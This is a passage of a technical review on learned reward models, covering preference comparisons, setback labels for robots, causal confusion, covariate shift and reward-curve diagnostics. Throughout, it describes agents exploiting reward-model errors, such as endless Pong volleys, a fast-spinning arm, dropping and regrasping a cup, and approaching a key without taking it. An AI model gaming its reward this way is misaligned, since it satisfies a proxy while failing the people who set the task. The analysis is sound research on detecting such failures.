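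This problem arose in the game Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface to deliver the divers and take on air. The agent didn't learn to surface in any version of the experiment. Ibarz and colleagues give two reasons. The labels didn't show how much more a full load of divers is worth than shooting enemies. And because the agent played what looked like one endless game, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the agent gained more than that from the extra time it spent shooting.

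The agent trained on learned reward scored about 500 points. The same algorithm trained on the game score reached 12,400, and the human expert's recorded games averaged about 74,000. Missing magnitudes explain only part of the gap between the two agents. The agent trained on the game score received the true reward at every step, while the agent trained on learned reward had labels for only a small share of its play. The reward model's loss on those labels was also 50% to 100% above the lowest possible value.

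A reward model that fits poorly can do little harm if it gets the large differences between clips right. In the racing game Enduro, the loss was more than four times the minimum, because nearly identical clips often differed by a single point and the reward model didn't learn these differences. It did learn that crashes are bad. The agent scored about 1,200, while an agent trained on the game score reached 1,930 and the human expert scored 641.

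### Which ambiguities change the best policy

A reward function is partially identifiable if several reward functions would produce exactly the same data, even in unlimited amounts. Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result. For training a policy, this means that the same policy is best under all of them.

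The table applies this test to the main changes that comparisons can miss.

| Change to the reward | When comparisons miss it | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by a positive constant | Raters never make mistakes | None |
| Potential shaping | Raters compare only whole episodes with the same starting state | None |
| Change the reward of a step that can never happen | Always | None |
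| Add a constant to every step | All clips have the same length | Can change it if the agent affects the episode's length |
| Move reward between kinds of step | Every clip contains the same number of each kind | Can change it |
| Stretch some differences without changing the order of the clips | Raters never make mistakes | Can change it |

Potential shaping is harmless because its effects cancel. Without discounting, the rewards it adds over a clip sum to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, so they sum to zero whenever the agent returns to its starting state. Some measures of the distance between two reward functions are therefore unaffected by it. The error in the cup example is not potential shaping, because dropping and regrasping the cup returns the robot to the same state but adds 1 to the total learned reward and nothing to the total true reward.

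More labels of the same kind can't remove an ambiguity that is present even with unlimited data. Later processing can't remove it either, because anything computed from an ambiguous source inherits its ambiguity, as Skalse and colleagues show. Resolving it requires a different kind of data, such as clips of other lengths, expert demonstrations or labels on individual steps.

### Labelling setbacks in robot recordings

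A robot experiment from October 2026 compares labels on whole trajectories with labels on local setbacks. Nie and colleagues train a model to estimate progress from the task instruction, recent camera images and, in some cases, a picture of the finished task. Its output $p_t$ runs from 0 to 1. The robot's reward at each step is then

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$$

where $r_t^{\text{task}}$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise in the simulated tasks, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor close to 1. If estimated progress falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when the cup drops, the robot loses about 0.3. If the estimate keeps rising to 0.65, the robot earns about 0.05 for dropping it.

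The added terms are potential-based shaping, so in theory even a bad progress model does not change which policy is best. But it can make learning much slower, and the experiment measures that slowdown.

The standard way to train a progress model is to label successful recordings by elapsed time, so that a frame halfway through gets 0.5. This doesn't work for a recording with a dropped cup, because progress falls and nobody knows by how much. Annotators can still say that there was less progress just after the drop than just before it. Nie and colleagues turn such judgements into a penalty. For a setback followed by a recovery, it is

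$$\left[\max\left(0,\; p_t - \min(p_{\text{before}}, p_{\text{recovered}}) + m\right)\right]^2$$

with a margin $m$ of at most 0.1. Suppose the model estimates 0.6 before the drop and 0.55 after the regrasp. Estimates up to 0.45 while the cup is on the table then cost nothing, and an estimate of 0.65 costs 0.04. Similar penalties cover stalls, attempts that get no further and losses that the robot never makes good.

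For the main comparison, the team trained one progress model on elapsed time in 2,000 ordinary successes, then trained copies of it further. One copy also learned from preferences between whole successful and failed attempts at the same task, while another learned from labels on setbacks and stalls. Both used the same 2,559 additional recordings. The team then froze each progress model and used it to train policies on four simulated tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark, with five random seeds per task.

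The table gives averages over the four tasks, with standard deviations across the seeds. Average success is taken over all of policy training, so it depends on how fast the policy learns as well as how good the final policy is. The last column is a separate check on 46 failed recordings in which a state was lost and the robot never restored it. It gives the share of frames after the loss that the model scored below the frame before it.

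| Training of the progress model | Average success during training | Success at last test | Later frames scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 14.9% ± 8.1 | 27.1% ± 24.4 | – |
| Elapsed time | 19.6% ± 10.1 | 46.1% ± 15.2 | 41.6% |
| Elapsed time and whole-trajectory preferences | 19.4% ± 14.3 | 46.9% ± 30.5 | 48.6% |
| Elapsed time and setback labels | 36.7% ± 7.8 | 74.7% ± 14.2 | 54.5% |
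| Setback labels only, in continued training | 8.3% ± 7.9 | 17.9% ± 14.6 | 58.9% |

Preferences made no difference to success on average, although the reward model had learned them well. It picked the successful attempt in 95.0% of held-out pairs across ten tasks, and in 98.3% on the four tasks used for policy training. The effect on success varied by task. With preferences, average success rose from 6.6% to 16.1% on one task and fell from 37.0% to 24.4% on another, but the spreads were larger than either change.

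The setback labels have a clearer but not overwhelming advantage of about 17 percentage points, roughly three standard errors above elapsed time alone and 2.4 above the version with preferences. A control with the same mix of recordings but no setback penalty reached only 19.1%, so the extra recordings alone don't explain the gain. But the team trained only one progress model of each kind, so the spread across seeds doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained them.

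In the check on failed recordings, the progress model behind the best policies scored only 54.5% of the later frames lower, little better than chance. The model trained further on setback labels alone did better on this check, but its policies did worse than those with no progress model. Its estimates varied by only 0.002 on average within a recording, so the robot received almost no reward for progress. This is the same problem of missing magnitudes, which the elapsed-time labels prevented by fixing the scale of the estimates.

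The experiment shows that a network can rank whole attempts well and still give poor rewards for steps, but it doesn't show how a standard reward model trained on the same preferences would have performed. In a standard reward model, the preference loss acts directly on the summed step rewards. Here a separate output of the network predicted the preferences, while the robot's reward came from the progress output. The two outputs shared most of the network, but nothing forced them to agree. Another limit is that Nie and colleagues were testing their own method.

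### Evidence in favour of trajectory comparisons

In March 2026, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues reported in *ROBOMETER* that comparing trajectories had clear benefits. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on more than a million recordings from people and 21 types of robot. The model takes an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It estimates progress and success at every frame of one video, and a separate output predicts which video shows the task done better.

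Some pairs showed a success and a failed or less complete attempt at the same task. Others combined videos of different tasks, and the video that didn't fit the instruction got a progress target of 0 throughout. For the rest, the team reversed part of a successful video and gave the reversed frames decreasing progress targets.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on recordings from unfamiliar settings, checking whether its final progress estimates put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding preferences raised it to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. The average gap between the final scores of successes and failures grew from 0.08 to 0.32.

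These measures use one score per attempt, so they test the same kind of judgement that the model learns from preferences. They don't show whether estimated progress falls at the right moment. In successful videos, the correlation between estimated progress and time was almost the same with progress labels alone (0.93) as in the full version (0.94).

Policy training on two simulated tasks gives more direct evidence. Policies learned faster with the full version than with either simpler version, and two to four times as efficiently as with the task reward alone. The team chose tasks that policies can eventually learn from the task reward alone, so these tests measure learning speed. On a real robot, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% on a simple task and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With RoboReward, a rival reward model, the success rates reached 55% and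 20%. These robot tests compare complete systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the preferences.

The reversed videos may explain part of the disagreement between the two teams. Each frame in these videos has its own target, and the targets fall as the video plays, so Robometer learns about setbacks from these labels as well as from comparisons. In one example, its estimate drops sharply when the robot lets go of a marker. But Nie and colleagues object that a reversed video can't contain a state that was missing from the original. For example, a reversed recording of a robot lifting a pot shows the pot returning to the table, but not lying on its side behind the stove.

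Nie and colleagues also tested Robometer on all 40 tasks in four LIBERO suites, after adapting it and their own model, Event2Reward, to the same recordings. Compared with the task reward alone, Robometer raised final success from 47.4% to 60.6% in one suite and from 26.8% to 40.9% in another, but lowered it from 66.4% to 56.4% and from 36.8% to 34.0% in the other two. Event2Reward beat the best alternative by 10 to 14 percentage points in every suite. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, success with Event2Reward reached 60.0% on three insertion tasks and 90.0% on three others, compared with 37.8% and 81.7% with Robometer.

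Robometer and the preference model in the Event2Reward experiment both predict preferences through a separate output. The standard method instead trains step rewards directly on preferences by summing the rewards over each trajectory. Neither paper used this method, so they don't show how it would compare with setback labels on the same recordings.

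## How reward models learn the wrong features and misjudge unfamiliar behaviour

Even with plenty of correct labels, a reward model must score unlabelled behaviour using the rule it learned from the data. That rule may depend on a feature that accompanied good behaviour without making it good. The policy may also do something so unlike the labelled clips that the data hardly constrain the score.

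*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a network that learns from a human driver. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network may learn to reward braking only when the light is on. In a simple game, the researchers worked out what wrong rule a network had learned.

### The wrong rule in a gridworld

The agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid towards a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. The reward model takes in the frames immediately before and after each move.

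Michaud and colleagues fitted the network directly to the true reward on moves made by an expert policy. They used no raters or comparisons, so human error can't explain what went wrong.

The network's outputs closely matched the true reward. To see how it produced them, the team measured how much a small change in each pixel changed the output. Almost all of the effect came from the second frame. This was surprising because the agent covers the goal block on reaching it, so the second frame alone can't show whether the agent reached the goal. The team guessed that the network followed a simpler rule, which was to output 0 if a goal block is visible in the second frame and 1 if none is.

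In the training environment, this rule gives the right answer every time, because the block disappears only when the agent covers it. To test their guess, Michaud and colleagues made frames by hand that the game would never produce:

| What the frames show | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, one of which the agent has just reached | 1 | Close to 0 |
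| Many goal blocks, one of which the agent has just reached | 1 | Large negative number |

A reward model that has learned the wrong rule can still train a good policy. The team built a second environment with a goal block in both corners. There, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a block and slightly negative otherwise. Both values were wrong, but reaching a block still earned more reward than anything else the agent could do. Policies trained on the learned reward did almost exactly as well as those trained on the true reward.

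Michaud and colleagues also describe an environment in which the rule would fail. If the grid contained an object that removed every goal block when touched, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the agent's true return would be 0. They didn't build this environment, but the hand-made frame with no goal block shows what the reward model would output.

Ibarz and colleagues' reward model for Seaquest learned a similar shortcut, relying mainly on the score display, which they had blacked out.

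### High accuracy and bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for the same fault in reward models trained on comparisons, using three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The reward model received measurements such as positions, speeds and forces instead of images. In the main experiment, these included everything needed to work out the true reward.

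A program correctly labelled every pair of trajectories by comparing their total true reward. The trajectories came from an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. The team used every pair within sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, which gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. They measured the reward models' accuracy on 1,770 held-out pairs from 60 other trajectories, then trained policies for a million steps on each learned reward. The results are averages over three runs.

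| Task | Comparisons | Held-out accuracy | True return of policy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4.0% |
| | 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5.3% |
| | 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| | *Trained on true reward* | – | −5.6 | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | −153.0 | 5.7% |
| | 7,140 | 96.0% | −45.4 | 43.7% |
| | 52,326 | 97.6% | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| | *Trained on true reward* | – | 128.9 | 99.0% |
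| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | −56.6 | 0.0% |
| | 7,140 | 91.8% | −68.0 | 0.3% |
| | 52,326 | 92.8% | −47.2 | 1.3% |
| | *Trained on true reward* | – | 248.4 | 97.0% |

In every case, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so a failure of the reinforcement learning doesn't explain these results. In Reacher with the most comparisons, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4.

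That Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the labelled data, joint speed was slightly correlated with true reward, and the reward model had learned to add a small bonus for speed. If the bonus is 0.01 per unit of speed, and speeds in the labelled trajectories stay below 5, it adds at most 0.05 per step, too little to change many comparisons. An arm spinning at a speed of 100 would get a bonus of 1 per step, far more than it could get by reaching the target.

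In Feeding, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The true reward falls with the distance between spoon and mouth, but the reward model learned to use the signed difference instead. The two rules agree from 20 centimetres in front of the face up to the mouth. Behind the mouth, the true reward falls again while the learned reward keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

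Tien and colleagues then removed the measurements that had no influence on the true reward, such as joint angles and joint speeds in Reacher. The policy improved drastically, and its performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these distractors they left in. Held-out accuracy changed only slightly. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because there the network was misusing the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward does depend on.

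In Itch Scratching, the tool has to touch the target at a new point each time, without too much force. The reward model had all the relevant measurements but didn't learn to combine them. When the team added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened, performance improved greatly.

A missing input can be just as damaging. In a separate set of Feeding runs, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time. When information about what happened to the food was removed from the reward model's input, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. The true reward still counted the food, so the policy could learn to keep it on the spoon.

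### Pong with labels only from the start of training

In a 2017 test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, so they covered only early behaviour. A program supplied the labels by comparing game scores, so they contained no human error. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

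Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the situations the agent encounters change during training. An untrained Pong player misses nearly every ball, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and very few scored ones. From these clips, a reward model can learn that a miss is worth −1 without learning that a winning shot is worth +1. If it gives 0 to everything except a miss, an endless volley earns 0, the highest possible total. Winning the point also earns 0, but the agent then has to play another ball, which it might miss.

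They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains. Tien and colleagues tested whether that is enough. After training a policy, they took 10 trajectories from it, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and trained both the reward model and the policy further. After 50 rounds of this, the reward model still predicted held-out comparisons very well, but the policy was still poor. New labels therefore don't guarantee a good policy, at least when each round only adjusts a reward model that has already learned the wrong rule.

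### Why training moves the policy away from the labelled data

Some of the change is ordinary progress, which would bring the agent into unfamiliar situations even with the true reward. Training on a learned reward adds a further push. The learned reward of any behaviour can be written as

$$\hat r = r + e$$

where $r$ is the true reward on the same scale and $e$ is the reward model's error. A policy can raise $\hat r$ by increasing $r$ or by increasing $e$, and the training algorithm can't tell which it has done. On behaviour like that in the labelled clips, large errors would usually produce wrong predictions, so the fit keeps them small. Elsewhere the labels impose no such limit. If the policy happens to try something that the reward model overrates, training makes that behaviour more frequent, and the policy moves further in the same direction. Errors in an ordinary classifier don't attract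 new inputs in this way. A program that mistakes some dogs for wolves doesn't cause people to send it more pictures of those dogs.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct answer for each input unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* applies the idea to reward models, defining a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well a model predicts preferences on its training data and on the outputs of the trained policy. Held-out accuracy doesn't measure this gap, because the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training data.

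Tien and colleagues found that policies did even worse when penalised for leaving the labelled region. They trained a network to distinguish the labelled data from a policy's behaviour, and subtracted from the learned reward a penalty based on the network's output. The network stayed fixed during policy training, so the policy could exploit the network's errors as well as those in the learned reward.

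### Language reward models on other data

More recent work finds similar problems in language models, though much of it tests reward models on fixed datasets instead of using them to train policies. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models trained on labels from a weaker model, a proposed way to supervise systems that people can't judge reliably. They trained a model of 1 to 2 billion parameters on the original labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those labels. They then tested both models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on other datasets with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

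Gains on the original dataset often failed to carry over to others. In one case, the larger model beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on held-out pairs but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. With a variant of the method that encourages confident predictions, the larger model did very well on the original dataset but fell 0.39 points behind its teacher on other data. Some of this may reflect differences in the datasets' raters and instructions rather than a failure to generalise, since the same answer may be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another.

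Le and colleagues suspected that training on a single dataset was replacing general features from pretraining with features specific to that dataset, so they added a penalty for moving the network's internal representations away from those of the pretrained model. When models were trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on another, the penalty raised their advantage over the teacher from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method came first or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even with the penalty, one model scored 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

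*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also provides some evidence from policy training. It measured true reward by whether a language model correctly complied with or refused a request. The policy learned faster and did better on a separate test set when the reward model was repeatedly adapted to the policy's latest answers than when it was trained once on older answers. This is what one would expect if the older reward model had become less accurate as the policy changed.

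### Biases inherited from the pretrained network

A language reward model starts from a network already trained on a vast amount of text. This training gives it useful features, which is why Le and colleagues tried to preserve them, but the model's scores can then reflect that text as well as the preference labels.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that, for this question, one developer's Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the same developer's Llama-based model, trained on the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

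Across 54 versions of such questions, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "family" and "friends". For questions about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words before reward-model training.

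They then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model of 2 to 3 billion parameters, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training, then stayed roughly constant after about the first third.

This result shows that the preference labels determined only part of the ranking, and the pretrained network determined the rest. It isn't evidence that either model contradicts its raters, because neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. Ordinary preference data probably contains few comparisons of one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so a model can fit nearly all of the data without changing how it ranks such words. The study measured scores and didn't train policies on them, but a reward model can push a policy towards one of these words over the other only if it ranks that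 word higher.

### Whether more labels and larger models help

More labels help most when the correct rule is easy for the network to express. Tien and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. The learned reward favoured the wrong policy with 780 comparisons, but with 52,326 it correctly gave the policy trained on the true reward a higher score, 816 against 191 for the policy trained on the learned reward. The policy trained on the learned reward still did badly, but here the team attributes this to the reinforcement learning.

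In Feeding, too, more comparisons brought steady improvement. In Itch Scratching they made little difference, and in Reacher the largest dataset gave the most successes but the worst true return. One reason may be that the variety of behaviour grew much less than the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 multiplies them by 67 but the trajectories by only 8, and all the trajectories came from the same mixture of expert and random actions. Comparing more of these trajectories doesn't necessarily teach the reward model how to score a fast-spinning arm.

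Training on more preference labels can produce a worse policy when some of the labels are wrong. In one test, a policy trained on 52,326 comparisons did worse than one trained on 7,140, with slightly under 3% of the labels wrong in each dataset.

Larger reward models gave no consistent benefit in these tasks, except in Feeding with the largest dataset, where results improved steadily as the network grew. Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, which ignores differences in scale and potential shaping and is 0 for equivalent rewards. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the labelled data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states visited during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

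These were networks with a few hundred units, trained from scratch. Results for large language models are more encouraging. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons based on votes for answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and then tested the models on quite different data. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written ones that are off topic or contain a false statement, loss fell steadily with more training data at every model size. The models also relied less on answer length as training went on.

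On questions with verifiable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two and got worse on harder ones. The smallest model didn't generalise to any. On tests of subjective preferences, more data brought no lasting improvement at any model size. Wang and colleagues suspect that the forum votes and the test labels reflect partly different preferences, in which case more votes can't remove the mismatch.

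Better training data can matter more than model size. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on carefully selected comparisons, beat a 70-billion-parameter model on five of seven benchmarks. But when it was used to pick the best of several answers to difficult science questions, giving it more answers to choose from didn't reliably improve the result. Having more answers did improve results for the larger models in the series.

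More data also reduces inherited biases, but unevenly. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons or more to substantially reduce the difference between their Llama-based and Gemma-based models. The same amount didn't close the gap between either of them and a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Another pair of models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved features of the original network. Larger base models may not help, since the difference between the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to "freedom" and "love" generally grew with model size.

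Even without these complications, each additional label tends to add less than the last. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on how much $M$ comparisons can improve a policy's average gold reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of many random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. If $p$ is 1, the limit is about 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by 37%.

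The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a label gives no information about answers outside the comparison. Real reward models generalise, but in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold reward still followed the predicted curve closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, while a straight line fitted badly. In these experiments the policy only selected or reweighted answers written by the starting model, which had also written all the labelled answers. Additional comparisons therefore brought diminishing returns even though the policy never produced an answer that the starting model would not have written.

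## Comparing learned and true reward along a trajectory

A learned reward curve plots the learned reward at every step of one trajectory, so it shows where the model wrongly rewards a dropped cup or a spinning arm. Held-out accuracy doesn't show where these errors occur. In a game or simulation that has a true reward, researchers can plot that too and look for steps where the two curves diverge.

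### Building the curves

The experimenter fixes the policy and the reward model, runs the policy for one trajectory, and records the true and learned rewards at each step. The Atari reward model of Ibarz and colleagues uses the observation at one step to estimate the reward that arrives at the next, so pairing each estimate with the true reward from the observation's own step would introduce a false delay.

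The learned reward has an arbitrary scale and zero point, so the experimenter next converts it to the scale of the true reward, usually by fitting a straight line, true ≈ *a* × learned + *b*, with a positive *a*. The experimenter then plots both rewards at each step, as sums over a short sliding window, and as running totals.

Suppose the robot with the cup takes ten steps and drops it at step 4:

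| Step | Event | True | Learned | Converted | True total so far | Converted total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Lifts the cup | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | Drops it | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 6 | Regrasps it | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 7 | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 8 | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 | 2.6 |
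| 9 | Places it on the shelf | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2 | 3.6 |

The converted reward is 1.27 times the learned reward, minus 0.15, the best fit to the nine steps other than the drop. The per-step learned curve peaks at the drop, where the true curve has a trough. The cumulative learned curve rises from 1.1 to 1.7 at the drop while the true one falls from 1 to 0, and the two stay about 1.6 apart for the rest of the episode. Over windows of three steps, the lowest true total is −1, for steps 3 to 5, but the learned total for those steps is 0.7.

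Fitting the line to all ten steps would give 1.02 times the learned reward minus 0.21. This would put the three successes at 0.7 instead of 1 and the idle steps at −0.1, so one error would distort the whole curve. It is safer to fit a single line to many trajectories, or to use a method that limits the influence of outliers. Fitting a separate line to each trajectory is risky because its offset could hide a reward that is too high throughout.

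The offset matters most for the cumulative curve. Without conversion, the learned total in this example would grow by 0.1 per idle step, reaching 100 after 1,000 such steps. Even the converted reward is off by about −0.02 per idle step, which adds up to −19 over 1,000 steps. A slow, steady drift between two long cumulative curves is therefore more likely to come from the offset than from any event, while a sudden change in the gap points to a particular step.

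### Why a high correlation can hide the error

The correlation between the true and learned rewards is 0.61 over the ten steps and 0.997 without step 4. If a recording had 1,000 steps, with one drop and the other kinds of step in the same proportions as before, the correlation would be 0.991, and most people would call the reward model excellent.

Correlation gives each step the same weight, so a rare event barely affects it. Dropping and regrasping the cup may be rare at first, but training can make it common because each cycle earns a converted learned reward of about 1.6, even though the true reward is 0.

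Correlating the cumulative curves is even worse. In the example, it gives 0.75, higher than the step-by-step figure, because any two curves that mostly rise will correlate. A list of the steps where learned and true reward differ most is more useful. Here the gap is 1.6 at step 4 and at most 0.1 at any other step.

### Shapes to look for

| Shape of the learned curve | Likely causes | When it does no harm |
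|---|---|---|
| Peak at an event that people dislike | Clip totals that left the step's reward open; a feature that usually accompanies good events; raters who couldn't see the problem | Later steps always take the extra reward back |
| No dip at a setback | Training mostly on successes; progress labels based on elapsed time; raters who reward approaching a goal but don't penalise moving away | The recovery earns nothing either |
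| Reward before the event | Raters who reward signs of progress; a visual cue that comes first | The agent loses the reward if it turns back |
| Reward after the event | A cue that appears late, such as an on-screen counter | The reward always follows, after a short delay |
| Steady reward during a loop | A positive offset; one-sided reward for progress | All episodes have the same length and every step has the same offset |
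| Flat curve | Too few informative labels; an input that lacks the relevant information | The policy is playing perfectly and the model has learned the optimal advantage |

Most shapes have several possible causes. For a peak at a drop, the experimenter can narrow these down by checking the labels for clips that contain drops. If raters preferred those clips to similar ones without a drop, the labels are wrong. If every clip with a drop also contained the regrasp, the labels may never have determined the reward of either step. If raters clearly preferred clips without drops and the model still rewards drops, the error arose in fitting the model. Altering the input can also help identify the cause, as with the hand-made gridworld frames that revealed the rule about visible goal blocks.

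### When two different curves mean the same thing

Potential shaping can greatly change a reward curve without changing the best policy. Suppose an agent walks five steps to a goal, and the true reward is 1 on arrival and 0 before. Let the potential start at 0, rise by 0.2 with each step, and return to 0 when the episode ends. Without discounting, shaping adds the change in potential to each step's reward, so the first four steps earn 0.2 each. The last step earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.8 as the potential returns to 0, which also leaves 0.2. The true curve is flat with a spike at the end, while the shaped curve is flat throughout. Their correlation is undefined because the shaped curve never varies, yet both rewards total 1 and favour the same behaviour.

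A faulty reward can produce the same flat curve. Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every step away from it. On a direct walk to the goal, it matches the shaped reward. The two differ only when the agent turns back, where the shaped reward is −0.2 and the faulty one is 0. Plotting only successful trajectories can't distinguish them, so the experimenter needs at least one recording with a detour or a setback.

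Loops are especially useful for testing whether shaping explains a difference between the learned and true rewards, because undiscounted shaping adds nothing over a loop. If the learned reward, after conversion, adds up to more than the true reward around a loop, the surplus can't come from shaping. The exact zero point matters for this test, because an offset of 0.05 per step adds 1 over a loop of 20 steps.

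A delay in the learned reward usually matters less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives ten steps late is worth about 90% of its value, and if every reward is equally late, the comparison between policies barely changes. A delay matters more when only some rewards are late, or when an episode can end before the reward arrives. Early rewards are more dangerous than late ones because the agent may collect the reward and then skip the event it was meant for.

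### Scatter plots for nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues compared true and learned reward in scatter plots. After successful training, they fixed the policy and its reward model and plotted many stretches of play as dots, with total true reward on one axis and total learned reward on the other. For each game, they made one plot with stretches of 25 steps, the length of a labelled clip, and another with stretches of 1,000 steps. If the two rewards differ only in scale and zero point, all the dots lie on a straight line. Where a program supplied the labels, the team used its most successful run in each game, so those plots show the method at its best.

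When a program supplied the labels, the learned reward generally followed the game score, and did so more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25. In Enduro, the reward models trained on human labels and on the program's labels were both well aligned, although the loss was more than four times its minimum. One-point differences raised the loss, but they are hard to see on a scatter plot next to the large effect of a crash.

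The loss can also be close to its minimum when the reward model has learned little. Any tie has a loss of at least 0.69, so a game with many ties has a high minimum. If nine pairs in ten are ties, the minimum is 0.62, and a reward model that outputs the same number for everything has a loss of 0.69, only 11% more. The loss stayed close to its minimum in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the two games in which most clips contain no points.

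In Q\*bert, the program's labels captured small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but human labels did not. Over 1,000 steps this hardly mattered, and both reward models aligned well with the score. Hero showed a similar pattern. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on the program's labels aligned with the score, but the one trained on human labels did not. Reward models trained on human labels also failed to align with the score in Breakout and Pong.

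### How an agent can exploit a badly timed reward

Learned and true reward correlate better when summed over longer windows if the errors cancel, or if some long stretches of play are consistently better than others and the learned reward reflects this. Adding more steps is not enough by itself, because if every short window had its own independent true reward and its own independent error, the correlation would be no higher over long windows than over short ones.

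Timing errors cancel almost completely when rewards are summed over long windows. Suppose the learned reward for an event always comes ten steps before the event. Of all the 25-step windows that contain at least one of the two, 57% contain only one. For 1,000-step windows, the figure is 2%. Learned and true reward would therefore appear to match almost perfectly in a plot of 1,000-step sums, but would often differ in a plot of 25-step sums.

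But an agent acts step by step, so it can collect the learned reward without causing the event that earns the true reward. Suppose picking up a key in a game is worth 1, but the reward model gives 1 for getting close to the key and 0 for picking it up. As long as the recorded policy always picks up the key after approaching it, the two rewards match over long windows. A new policy could approach the key and turn away 30 times in 1,000 steps, earning a learned reward of 30 and a true reward of 0. Neither scatter plot would show this behaviour, because the recorded policy never did it, but the poor match over short windows would be a warning. Ibarz and colleagues likewise blame coarse alignment over short windows for making learned rewards exploitable in games where the timing of rewards matters.

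### A noisy curve that trained a usable policy

Michaud and colleagues plotted predicted reward over time for Breakout and Seaquest. As in the gridworld, they had fitted their reward models directly to the true reward, which was 1 for scoring and 0 otherwise. The score was visible on screen, unlike in the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues.

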